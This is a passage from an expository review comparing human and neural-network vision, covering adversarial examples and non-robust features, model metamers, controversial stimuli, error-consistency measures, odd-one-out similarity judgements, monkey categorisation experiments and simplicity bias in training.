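An invented example shows how a feature can be both reliable and fragile. Suppose pictures have 10,000 pixels, each on average half a brightness level above a reference value in cat pictures and half a level below it in dog pictures. Independent random variation of about 10 levels in each pixel hides this difference. But the sum over all pixels averages +5,000 for cats and −5,000 for dogs, with a standard deviation of only 1,000, so its sign almost always identifies the animal. If y is +1 for cats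 and −1 for dogs, and f(x) is the sum scaled to unit variance, then E[y · f(x)] is 0.98. Darkening every pixel of the cat pictures by one level and brightening every pixel of the dog pictures by one level shifts each sum by 10,000, and the average becomes −0.98. Ordinary training still rewards a network for using this feature.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such features. One of their collections was CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They proceeded as follows:

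1. They trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled photographs.
2. They chose a wrong target for each training photograph. In one version the target was random. In the other it followed a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog got the target "cat".
3. They changed the pixels slightly until the network gave the target as its answer.
4. They replaced the correct label with the target. To a person, the collection now looked mislabelled, with pictures that plainly showed dogs under the label "cat".
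5. They trained a new network on this collection and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

The table gives the new networks' accuracy on the normal photographs.

| Training collection | CIFAR-10 | Reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, targets by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

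Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10 per cent accuracy. The last row, for the fixed rule, is the strongest evidence. Under that rule, a network that learned from the visible animals would call every normal dog a cat and get every photograph wrong. The new network must therefore have learned "cat" from the slight changes, and what it learned also held for real cats. The version with random targets is weaker evidence because a little information about the target may leak into the visible features. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh, which found that this leak could account for a small part of the accuracy.

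They also ran the experiment in reverse, starting with a network trained on images that had been altered by small, deliberate disturbances but kept their correct labels. This method, called adversarial training, also raises shape bias. For each photograph, they computed a new picture that kept mainly what this network responded to. A network trained in the ordinary way on the new pictures was accurate on normal photographs and much harder to fool.

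Some adversarial examples do not depend on useful features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that do not carry over to other networks and cannot be used to train a new network to classify well. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights.

Non-robust features may also be more familiar to people than the experiment suggests. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them respond to small, highly predictive parts that people also see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. That would fit the evidence from shuffled photographs that CNNs depend on local shape. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that non-robust features are as useful as natural ones, arguing that if they were, a network should be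 able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

### Noise that a network treats as a photograph

Adversarial examples show that a network can react strongly to differences that people ignore. It can also ignore differences that matter to people. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues looked for such cases by computing model metamers, images that differ from a photograph but produce nearly the same responses inside a network. The term comes from research on human perception, where metamers are physically different stimuli, such as two mixtures of light, that look the same.

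They first ran a photograph through a network and recorded the responses A of all the units at one stage. They then started from random noise, with responses A′ at that stage, and adjusted its pixels over 24,000 steps to reduce

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖,

the difference between the two sets of responses relative to the size of the original ones. They kept an image only if its responses matched the photograph's better than those of unrelated images would by chance, and if the network gave both the same label. Each stage computes its responses from the one before, so a match at one stage carries through to the end.

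About 20 people in each experiment saw photographs and metamers for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and chose among sixteen icons. They recognised at least about 89 per cent of the photographs. Metamers from early stages looked much like the photographs, and for most networks people recognised them fully. People recognised fewer metamers from deeper stages, and their performance was near chance, about 6 per cent, at the last stages. Each network recognised its own late-stage metamers as well as the photographs, but many looked like noise to people. All ten standard vision networks showed this decline, including five trained on larger image collections than the usual ImageNet.

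Texture bias does not explain why people struggle to recognise these metamers, since metamers of networks trained on images with misleading textures were just as hard to recognise. Metamers of networks trained without labels were also hard to recognise. Adversarial training made metamers from late layers easier for people to recognise, but never as easy as photographs.

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to nearly 30 other networks. These generally failed to recognise the late metamers of a standard ResNet-50, as people had. Across 219 stages of different vision networks, other networks recognised largely the same metamers as people did. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this. In its tests, which included a ViT, late metamers of single networks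 were still unrecognisable, but metamers were easier to recognise when the procedure switched between several networks while computing the image.

People might also have metamers that others don't share, but nobody can compute them, because that would require detailed access to a person's brain responses. Feather and colleagues argue that a recognition system doesn't have to have such a large mismatch with people, since changes to the models' training and design reduced it considerably.

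### Letting people decide between two models

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, compute images on which two models disagree and then ask people what they see. For models A and B and categories a and b, they score an image x by

c(x) = min{p_A(a | x), p_B(b | x)},

where p_A(a | x) is the probability that model A gives to category a. The score is high only if A is confident of one category, say a 7, and B of the other, say a 3. A person who sees one digit cannot agree with both, so the answer counts against at least one model.

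In the first experiment, 30 people rated which digits were present in 720 of these images and 100 ordinary images of handwritten digits. Golan and colleagues compared nine models. Most were discriminative, meaning they had only learned to assign labels to images. When two such models disagreed, the image usually looked meaningless to people. Adding pictures without digits to one model's training data did not fix this. A generative model learns what the images of each category look like and chooses the category that best accounts for the picture. When a discriminative model disagreed with a generative one, people nearly always saw the digit the generative model had chosen.

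A generative model also predicted people's ratings best over the whole set. In a second experiment, with small photographs and 60 people, the best predictor was a hybrid model that had learned both to label images and to model what they look like. On the controversial images alone, however, it was not significantly better than adversarially trained networks. In both experiments, other people's average ratings predicted a person's ratings better than any model did. On ordinary test pictures, discriminative models came closest to people instead.

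Images that look meaningless to people are a doubtful test of category boundaries, because classifiers are trained to tell categories such as cats and horses apart, but not to tell them from noise. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by searching only among pictures from BigGAN, a program that generates images resembling ImageNet photographs. They compared four adversarially trained classifiers, two CNNs and two transformers, in pairs and produced 1,008 pictures on which the two classifiers in a pair disagreed. For example, one might answer "lion" and the other "race car". For each picture, ten people chose between the two labels with no time limit.

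Each picture was built to set two of the four classifiers against each other, and a person's choice always matched exactly one of them. The four classifiers' agreement with people therefore had to average 50 per cent. One classifier could still have stood out, but all four rates fell between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent. In a simulation, a classifier that shared people's category preferences reached about 86 per cent on such pictures, which would have pushed its rivals below 50. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time.

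Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures, which provides better evidence of a general mismatch. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. The classifiers that best resisted small disturbances did not agree with people more often. The 14-percentage-point gap applies only to pictures on which robust classifiers disagree and is not an estimate for everyday photographs.

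### People's guesses about adversarial images

People can often guess how a network labels an image that seems meaningless. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people 48 computer-generated patterns that AlexNet classified as familiar objects such as "bagel" and "pinwheel". For each pattern, participants chose between the network's label and a label from another pattern. They picked the network's label 74 per cent of the time, and 98 per cent of them did better than chance. When participants chose from all 48 labels, 88 per cent still did better than chance. The figure was 90 per cent when the researchers did not mention a machine and asked only, "What is this?"

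In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) object that counting the participants who scored above chance hides how seldom they agreed with the network. With 48 patterns and 48 labels, guessing produces one match on average, so a participant with two matches counted as agreeing with the network. By this method, about 45 per cent of blindfolded participants would also have counted as agreeing. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the average agreement for each task.

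| Task | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern: network's label or a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Pattern: network's first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
| Pattern: 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Coloured static: eight images | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digit: nine choices | 16% | 11% |
| Photograph with a small altered patch: two labels | 73% | 50% |
| Altered three-dimensional object: two labels | 60% | 50% |

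All the averages were above chance, but when there were 48 labels to choose from, no participant agreed with the network on as many as half the patterns. A few patterns looked like their category, such as one of a chain-link fence. For many others, Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people had used a rough cue such as colour to rule out unlikely labels.

To test this, they chose ten of the patterns and offered people the network's label alongside wrong ones that fit the same obvious cue. For a glowing orange curve that the network labelled "volcano", the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People chose the network's label 28.5 per cent of the time, barely above the 25 per cent expected by chance, compared with 49.8 per cent when the wrong labels were random. The researchers had picked the competing labels by eye to make the task hard, so neither figure is a natural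 measure of agreement. Still, the network was more than 99 per cent confident with all 1,000 labels available, so it evidently extracted something from these patterns, beyond the colours and curves, that people did not.

Veerabadran and colleagues studied the subtler kind of adversarial example, a photograph with faint changes. Under normal viewing, people name the object in such a photograph, so the researchers showed two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as participants liked. For example, they altered a photograph of an omelette towards "cat" in one version and towards another category in the other, then asked which looked more like a cat. Both versions showed the same omelette, so the object itself gave participants no basis for choosing.

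With changes of at most 2 brightness levels out of 255, people chose the version that the alteration favoured in 52 per cent of trials. The effect was small but statistically reliable, and it grew with larger changes. A network not used to make the alterations chose the same version 85.3 per cent of the time. People's choices also shifted when the researchers asked about the second category instead, so a preference for the sharper or less distorted picture cannot explain them.

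These changes therefore do affect human perception, but only very slightly. People also preferred pictures altered using a transformer to those altered using a CNN. The transformer's changes followed the edges in the photograph more closely, which may be why they influenced people more.

### Images that a model never meets in use

The networks that learned from apparently mislabelled pictures went on to classify normal photographs, so the patterns that adversarial alterations exploit must occur in those photographs and be informative there. Ordinary networks respond to the same patterns, so they probably use them in everyday classification too, though the experiment doesn't measure how much accuracy depends on them. Optimised noise is easier to dismiss than adversarial examples. A classifier for wildlife photographs will not receive noise optimised to match a zebra, so its response to that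 noise might seem irrelevant to the content of its category "zebra".

The objection has more force against metamers. If an image that looks like noise produces the same responses as a photograph of a zebra, the network can answer "zebra" without a visible zebra. But it may still detect the zebra's shape in every normal photograph, using measurements that only an artificially optimised image would match without that shape. A metamer matched at a late layer is therefore good evidence that the network's rule differs from a person's, but it doesn't show much about which cues the network uses on real animals.

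Two models can agree on nearly all normal photographs and still use different cues, as when one recognizes cows by the grass around them and the other by their shape. An experimenter who suspects that a model relies on the background can test it with cows on a beach. When nobody knows which cues to separate, an algorithm can generate controversial images, which the two models classify differently. These images are most informative when people agree on what they show.

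The images a model receives in use can also change. Zhou and Firestone mention that someone could alter a speed-limit sign so that a self-driving car reads 45 as 75. An attacker can choose images that ordinary photography would never produce.

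## Comparing mistakes and judgements of similarity

In the invented cow example, the grass rule and the shape rule were each right on 95 per cent of ordinary photographs, but they failed on different ones. Comparing mistakes can therefore reveal a difference that accuracy scores don't show, even when nobody knows which cues to separate. Researchers also compare which objects people and networks treat as alike, and that comparison works even when neither makes a mistake.

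### How far two observers' mistakes overlap

Two observers who are usually right will agree on most pictures by chance alone. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure they call error consistency:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the share of pictures on which both observers are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, chance produces an agreement of

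c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Suppose two observers are each right on 80 of 100 pictures. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they agree on 76 pictures, κ is (0.76 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.25. The table shows this case beside three others with the same accuracies.

| Errors of the two observers | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same picture | 60 | 40 | 0 | −0.25 |
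| Unrelated | 64 | 32 | 4 | 0 |
| The worked case | 68 | 24 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Always on the same pictures | 80 | 0 | 20 | 1 |

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give κ a more concrete meaning. For two equally accurate observers, κ is the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other, answering the rest independently, to produce their observed agreement. Copying a quarter of the answers gives an agreement of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.68 = 0.76, as in the worked case.

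The score is harder to interpret when the accuracies differ. If one observer is right on 95 of 100 pictures and another on 80, they can agree on at most 85, which happens when all five of the first observer's failures are among the second's 20. Chance agreement is 0.77, so κ can't exceed 0.08 / 0.23, or about 0.35. An observer who is always right has a κ of 0 with anyone who makes mistakes. A network's κ with people can therefore fall just because it makes fewer errors.

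Klein and colleagues recommend choosing pictures on which people are right half the time. The score then equals the share of copied answers, whatever the network's accuracy. A very accurate network still can't copy many of people's answers, because half of them are wrong.

Error consistency also needs a lot of data, because it depends mostly on the few pictures that observers get wrong. In a set of 160 pictures, a common size in this research, the worked case would have about 13 shared failures, compared with about 6 by chance. Klein and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a set of the same size from the tested pictures, allowing repeats, and recalculating κ each time. In their simulations with a true κ of 0.5, 95 per cent of the results still spanned a range of about 0.2 with 400 pictures. They suggest using at least 1,000 pictures per observer.

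### Networks that fail together

Geirhos and colleagues first applied the measure to sixteen CNNs trained on ImageNet and to the ten people who had seen the original conflict images, line drawings and silhouettes. On the conflict images, an answer counted as correct if it matched the shape. Pairs of people had an average κ of 0.331, while ResNet-50 paired with a person averaged 0.068. AlexNet, then eight years old, averaged 0.080. The researchers concluded that people and CNNs very probably use different strategies.

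The conclusion fits the other evidence, but these scores support it less than they seem to. People gave the shape's category for 62 to 86 per cent of the conflict images, and ResNet-50 for 18 per cent. With accuracies so far apart, ResNet-50's average score could have been at most about 0.12, even if it had been right only on images that people also got right. Its actual average was more than half of that. The scores for line drawings have the same problem, since people were right on 61 to 96 per cent of the drawings and the CNNs on 14 to 38 per cent. So the low scores add little to the finding that these networks seldom answer by shape.

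The cap also complicates a result that seems to link shape bias with human-like errors. Training on pictures with misleading textures raised a network's shape bias from about 21 to 81 per cent and its κ with people from 0.07 to 0.20. But answers based on shape counted as correct in this comparison, so the training also brought the network's accuracy closer to people's and raised the highest κ it could reach.

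CNNs have similar accuracies to one another, so the cap has little effect on comparisons between them. Geirhos and colleagues were surprised to find that CNNs agreed with one another even more than people did. The highest κ, 0.793, was between two networks from different families, one with 18 layers and the other with 121. They also examined CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system. It is recurrent, meaning that it passes signals through the same stages repeatedly. Its κ was 0.711 with ResNet-50 and 0.066 with people, so on this measure it behaved like an ordinary CNN.

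CNNs trained on the same photographs misclassify much the same pictures when those pictures were not optimised for a particular network. The metamer experiments, by contrast, used noise optimised to make one network respond as it would to a photograph. Other networks generally failed to recognise this noise because it exploits the peculiarities of the first network's weights.

### When networks became as accurate as people

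A larger comparison, in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), covered 52 models and 17 kinds of altered picture, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs with added noise. The model most consistent with people was a ViT trained with CLIP's method, but people were still more consistent with one another than any model was with them.

When Klein and colleagues added intervals to these results, the gap between people and models remained, but many differences between models did not. Every model's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. The broad order was more stable, and on average about 94 per cent of pairs of models kept their order when the researchers resampled the data. The benchmark can distinguish a very human-like model from a very unhuman one, but it can't reliably rank two similar models. On Brain-Score, a public ranking that uses the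 same human data, any of the top ten models could have been the second best.

More recent models are accurate enough for a fairer comparison with people. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports that a large CLIP model was right on 78 per cent of the benchmark's pictures and people were right on 72 per cent. The model's average κ with people was 0.28, compared with 0.43 between people. A model built from an image generator reached 0.31, and blurring the pictures before showing them to the CLIP model raised its κ to 0.37.

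Answers chosen to suit a whole group of people can agree with its members better than they agree with one another, so the score between people isn't an upper limit for models. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible average κ with the human participants is 0.67. The answers that reach it would be right only 67 per cent of the time, however, and κ falls towards 0 as accuracy approaches 100 per cent. To get the highest score, a model would have to fail on many of the pictures that people fail on.

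### Distortions that nobody has practised

The older test pictures have another weakness. Noise and blur are rare in ImageNet but common on the web, so a model trained on billions of web pictures may have been trained on them. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web. In one, they divided a photograph into tiles and replaced each with another photograph of similar average colour. In another, they scattered small pieces of other photographs over the original like stickers. They applied each distortion at five strengths to photographs from sixteen categories.

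Nineteen people saw each picture for two and a half seconds before choosing a category. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the distortions and the average over all six. EVA is a very large transformer, and the ResNet-50 was trained with a modern recipe.

| Observer | Mosaic of photographs | Shifted strips and colours | Checkerboard of light and dark | Stickers | All six |
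|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 50.8 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 29.1 | 47.0 |
| EVA | 48.8 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 7.0 | 19.9 |

EVA matched the average person on the first two distortions and did far better on the other two. A few years earlier, people had easily outperformed networks on distorted pictures. The stickers cover about 66 to 92 per cent of the object, depending on how many there are. Li and colleagues suspect that the models identify the category from the remaining bits of background, but they did not test this by changing the background.

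The models' κ with people ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45, though Li and colleagues report 0 to 0.4 for the same comparison in their main text. They conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. But the range is hard to judge because each participant saw different pictures and there is no score between people for comparison. On the 2021 benchmark, a model with a κ of 0.45 would have been as consistent with people as they were with one another.

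Mixing weak and strong distortions could also produce shared errors by itself. Suppose two observers are each right on 40 per cent of the most distorted pictures, which make up a fifth of the set, and on 90 per cent of the rest. Within each group of pictures, their errors are unrelated. Both have an overall accuracy of 80 per cent and they agree on 76 per cent of the pictures, so κ is 0.25, the same as in the worked case. Two observers who use entirely different cues could get this score, because a badly distorted picture is hard to identify by any cue.

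The uneven accuracies in the table are therefore better evidence of a difference than the κ values. A checkerboard of light and dark squares nearly halves people's accuracy and hardly affects EVA, so the two probably do not use the same information in the same way.

### Opposite results on silhouettes

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, August 2026) reported for the first time that some models shared people's mistakes on silhouettes as much as people shared one another's. The study tested 45 models (15 image encoders, seven open vision-language models and 23 commercial ones) on 80 of the 160 silhouettes from the original texture study and compared them with the ten people who had seen these pictures. The table shows the people and eight of the models.

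| Observer | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 0.315 |
| ViT trained on labels | 76.2% | 0.218 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.319 |

Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than the average person. Four of these, all commercial, matched the average κ between people: GPT-5.4 and the three models with the highest scores in the table. The other 30 did not. Their greater accuracy doesn't explain why, because κ could still be as high as 0.62 between a model that is right on 85 per cent of the pictures and a person who is right on 72 per cent.

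The four models' scores don't show that they are more typical of people than people are. Pairs of people had scores between 0.15 and 0.81, and the most typical person had a κ of 0.616 with the other nine. A model that gets 77.5 per cent of 80 silhouettes right makes only 18 mistakes, and 80 is far fewer than the 1,000 pictures that Klein and colleagues recommend. On another set of pictures, some of the four might fall below the human average, and some models that are now just below that average might rise above it.

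A second measure also suggests that some of these models share people's mistakes. Athreya and Malladi counted how often each model gave the most common human answer, right or wrong. GPT-5.5 did so for 80 per cent of the silhouettes, more often than it gave the correct answer, so it must have made some of the same specific errors as people, such as mistaking one particular animal for another. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the most common human answer for 71 per cent, less often than it gave the correct one.

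These accuracies seem to contradict Mugihiko Kato and Biyu He's finding that people outperformed every one of more than 200 networks on silhouettes. The choice of models can't be the whole explanation, since even ResNet-50 outperformed people in Athreya and Malladi's test. But Athreya and Malladi obtained the network's answers differently from Geirhos and colleagues, who had used its ordinary ImageNet labels, grouped into sixteen categories, and found that it classified 54 per cent of the silhouettes correctly. Athreya and Malladi averaged the numbers the network computed for five other silhouettes in each category and assigned each test picture to the category with the nearest average.

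This method includes a little training on silhouettes and measures what information the encoders' numbers contain. As in the experiments with fragmented outlines and shaded objects, the network contains more information about shape than its usual answers show. Networks can therefore recognise silhouettes poorly when they answer normally, as Kato and He found, even though a readout fitted to the same networks can do well.

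The vision-language models had no such practice. They were given the sixteen category names and answered in text, with no limit on viewing time, whereas people saw each silhouette for a fifth of a second. People would probably have scored higher with more time. Sixteen categories also allow fewer wrong answers than the 48 in Kato and He's study. The silhouettes and the human answers have been public for years, so the commercial models may have been trained on some of them. Athreya and Malladi's results therefore don't establish that models recognise outlines better than people do.

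### The odd one out

Mistakes are informative only if observers make enough of them, and both people and good networks make too few on ordinary photographs. In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. There is no correct answer, so the task doesn't depend on mistakes. Researchers often use pictures from THINGS, a large database of objects such as dogs, lemons and tables.

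When people pick the odd one out of three objects, the third object affects which properties matter. Suppose someone sees a lemon, a banana and a yellow tennis ball. A person who thinks of fruit will pick the ball, while one who goes by outline will pick the banana. Colour doesn't help, since all three are yellow. Over many such triplets, the choices show which objects a person treats as similar.

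A network can do the odd-one-out task without being trained for it. It computes a list of numbers for each picture, and researchers measure how similar two pictures are by the cosine of the angle between their lists, as Bersch and colleagues did for categories. The picture left out of the most similar pair is the odd one out.

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2023), by Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues, used this method to study what makes networks' judgements match people's. A network's size and design made almost no difference, but its training data and task mattered much more. Networks trained on larger, more varied datasets generally matched people better than those trained on ImageNet alone. The networks matched people's judgements about animals and food well, but did worse with things connected with royalty or sport.

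Muttenthaler and colleagues then used human choices to learn a linear transformation. It stretches and mixes a network's existing numbers without changing the network. A transformation learned from one set of human judgements substantially improved agreement with people on two other sets. The networks must therefore have already contained much of the information people use, but it had too little weight in the original similarities.

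Athreya and Malladi gave 500 THINGS triplets to their 45 models and counted how often each made the most common human choice. For 86.3 per cent of the triplets, people's most common choice was the same on repeated testing. Always picking the same position would have scored 39 per cent on this set. The best image encoder, CLIP, scored 49.8 per cent, and the best model overall, GPT-5.5, scored 56.2 per cent. None of the seven open vision-language models did better than always picking one position.

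Agreement with people on one task is a poor predictor of agreement on the other. Claude Opus 4.6 had the most human-like errors on silhouettes but made the most common human choice for only 40.4 per cent of the triplets. GPT-5-Nano had a κ of 0.29 on silhouettes but scored 54.6 per cent on triplets. Anyone claiming that a model "sees like a person" therefore needs to specify the task.

### Visual and semantic dimensions

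A percentage of matching choices doesn't show what the choices depend on. To find out, Florian Mahner and colleagues looked for the dimensions behind them in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, which came out in 2025. The method gives every object a small set of scores, such as how animal-like or how round it is, and adjusts these scores until they predict the observed choices. If x_id is the score of object i on dimension d, the similarity of two objects is

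s_ij = Σ_d x_id x_jd,

so a pair is similar when both objects score high on the same dimensions. The predicted probability that object k is the odd one out is

exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk)).

The procedure produces dimensions without labels, and researchers interpret each one by looking at the objects that score highest on it. The same procedure works on people's choices and on a network's, so researchers can compare the two sets of dimensions.

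Both the human and the network sets contained visual dimensions, which describe appearance, and semantic dimensions, which describe what kind of thing an object is. Semantic dimensions were more important for people, while visual ones clearly dominated in the network. Some of the network's dimensions looked easy to interpret from their top-scoring pictures, but they differed substantially from the human ones when compared more closely.

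In the invented triplet, a network that groups the lemon with the ball may therefore have good information about both objects but give more weight to their roundness than to the fact that one of them is a fruit. This result concerns an image network and may not hold for vision-language models, which also learn from words.

### Categories that monkeys can and cannot learn

People learn about objects from language and culture as well as from looking at them, so researchers can use monkeys to estimate how much can be learned from looking alone. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A battery of image classification challenges reveals shared and distinct object categorization*, trained three macaques to sort pictures by a rule they had to learn from feedback. The monkey dragged each picture to one of two boxes on a touchscreen. The picture then appeared under the correct box, and the monkey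 got juice if it had chosen that one.

The first rule separated animate things from inanimate ones. Within about six days, the monkeys were right on roughly 90 per cent of the 96 training pictures, and they also did well on new pictures the first time they saw them. Their errors made some sense, since they had trouble with a coiled snake and with a roast chicken, which counted as inanimate. They later learned several other rules, including natural versus man-made and mammals versus other animals.

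Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the monkeys were only comparing new pictures with ones they remembered. They trained the monkeys on 100 photographs from THINGS and tested them on more than 1,500 others for each rule. The monkeys sorted kinds of object they had not seen in training about as well as new examples of familiar kinds. When the researchers assigned kinds of object to the two boxes at random, the monkeys learned more slowly and did worse on new pictures.

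No single cue seems to explain the monkeys' success. On the animate rule, they were right 73 to 88 per cent of the time with cartoons, silhouettes and close-ups of animals without visible legs. They could still tell natural objects from man-made ones without colour, and mammals from other animals when the researchers distorted the fur texture. They failed on pictures that kept only intermediate features, such as texture and coarse form, and left the objects unrecognisable.

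Some rules proved too hard. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new pictures for two rules that depend heavily on human knowledge. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Rule | Monkeys | Networks trained on images alone | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected with fire or with water | 46–64% | 53–75% | nearly all correct |
| From Western or Eastern culture | at chance | 46–60% | nearly all correct |

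The first rule groups a lighter with a fire extinguisher, although they look different. The second rule groups mooncakes with Chinese knots, and crowns with Easter eggs. CLIP did better than chance on both rules. When Zhang and colleagues compared scores picture by picture across all the tasks, the monkeys' scores were most like those of networks trained on images alone, and people's scores were most like those of CLIP and SigLIP2, which were trained on images with text.

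Language is only one possible explanation for the difference. CLIP also learned from a much larger and more varied collection of images than the ImageNet networks did, and may have seen many more mooncakes. The monkeys grew up in a laboratory, so they lacked experience with cultural objects as well as words for them. And because people made so few mistakes, their resemblance to CLIP may partly reflect CLIP's greater success on the hardest rules.

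To compare people with monkeys on the easier rules, Zhang and colleagues had to use response times as well as accuracy. They fitted a model in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold for one of the two answers. Evidence builds up faster for easy pictures, so its speed measures difficulty even for people who always answer correctly. Pictures that were easy for people tended to be easy for monkeys too, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.43, which leave most of the variation unexplained.

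### The same answers from different cues

Geirhos and colleagues describe shared errors as a necessary but insufficient sign of a shared strategy. They give the example of two programs that sort a list by different methods but always return the same result, so comparing their outputs could not tell them apart. A low κ between equally accurate observers is therefore more informative than a high one, because it shows that they find different pictures difficult. A high κ may only mean that the same pictures are difficult for everyone.

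Error consistency also doesn't depend on which wrong answer was given. If a person calls a dark silhouette of a bear a dog and a network calls it an oven, the measure counts this as agreement. Counting matches with the most common human answer, as Athreya and Malladi did, avoids this problem, but it still doesn't show whether the same part of the outline misled the person and the network.

Judgements of similarity are limited in a related way because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, researchers can't control which properties an animal uses to decide that two objects are alike. They therefore trained explicit rules, but a learner can also satisfy a rule in several ways. Wang (2026), commenting on the monkey study in *Visual Categorization*, imagines a learner who sees a flamingo in one group and a tuna in the other. The rule could be birds versus fish, pink versus grey, or animals that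 fly versus animals that swim. A penguin would distinguish the first rule from the third because it is a bird that swims.

Like Wang's penguin, the monkeys' silhouettes and distorted fur remove a cue that the training pictures contained. The study's reviewers recommend extending the model comparisons to the secondary monkey experiments. That could show whether a network that matches a monkey's scores on ordinary pictures also copes when the same cues are removed.

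## Why training favours some cues over others

A network can usually sort its training photographs by any of several cues. In experiments with artificial data, where researchers control how well each cue predicts the label, networks often favour a less predictive cue over the most predictive one.

### Simple cues

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) uses examples made of separate numbers, each of which could serve as a cue. It defines a cue's simplicity by how many straight pieces the best decision boundary needs. In the simplest cue, called linear, one category has only negative values and the other only positive ones, so a single threshold separates them. In a more complex cue, the categories alternate in five bands along the number line, so separating them takes four thresholds. Either cue alone determines the category perfectly.

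Each example contained one linear cue and 49 five-band cues. To find out which cues a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a cue's values among the examples, which broke its connection with the label. Shuffling the linear cue reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling all 49 five-band cues at once changed neither their answers nor their confidence. Networks trained without the linear cue reached 100 per cent accuracy with the same number of examples, so they were able to learn the five-band cues.

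Networks relied on the linear cue even when it was the worse predictor. Shah and colleagues made it noisy, so that the best rule based on it was right 95 per cent of the time, and paired it with perfectly reliable seven-band cues. Networks of six sizes still used the linear cue alone and scored about 95 per cent on new examples. They scored between 98 and nearly 100 per cent on the training examples, so they had apparently memorised most of the exceptions instead of switching to a cue that would have classified them all correctly.

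The same thing happened with pictures that joined a handwritten 0 to a car or a handwritten 1 to a truck. ResNet-50 and three other CNNs relied entirely on the digit, although one of these networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone. This may be avoidable. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a way to get networks to use the vehicles in the same task, by treating the top-ranked components of a network as its most important features.

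Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias, and Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, define it rigorously and establish it for small networks. It is less certain that it applies to photographs. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that the spurious cues in real pictures are simple, since nobody can count the straight pieces needed to recognise elephant skin. Texture is plausibly a simple cue, because a network can detect it patch by patch and add up the evidence, as a BagNet does, whereas recognising the arrangement of parts requires relating patches to one another. But simple cues need not be fine surface detail. In tasks that depend on texture, *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that networks relied on a few coarse components of the image, although the many fine ones predicted the label better.

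### When more data pays for a complex rule

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an account of when a network should give up a simple cue. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total cost of a rule is

L + N × c,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples, and c is the average number of bits needed to record each label given the rule's prediction. A complex rule has a large L, which it can recover only by saving a little on each of many examples.

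Suppose a grass rule takes 100 bits to describe and a further 0.3 bits per photograph, which is about right for a rule with 95 per cent accuracy. A shape rule takes 1,000 bits to describe but only 0.1 bits per photograph. Guessing between two equally common categories needs no bits to describe and 1 bit per photograph.

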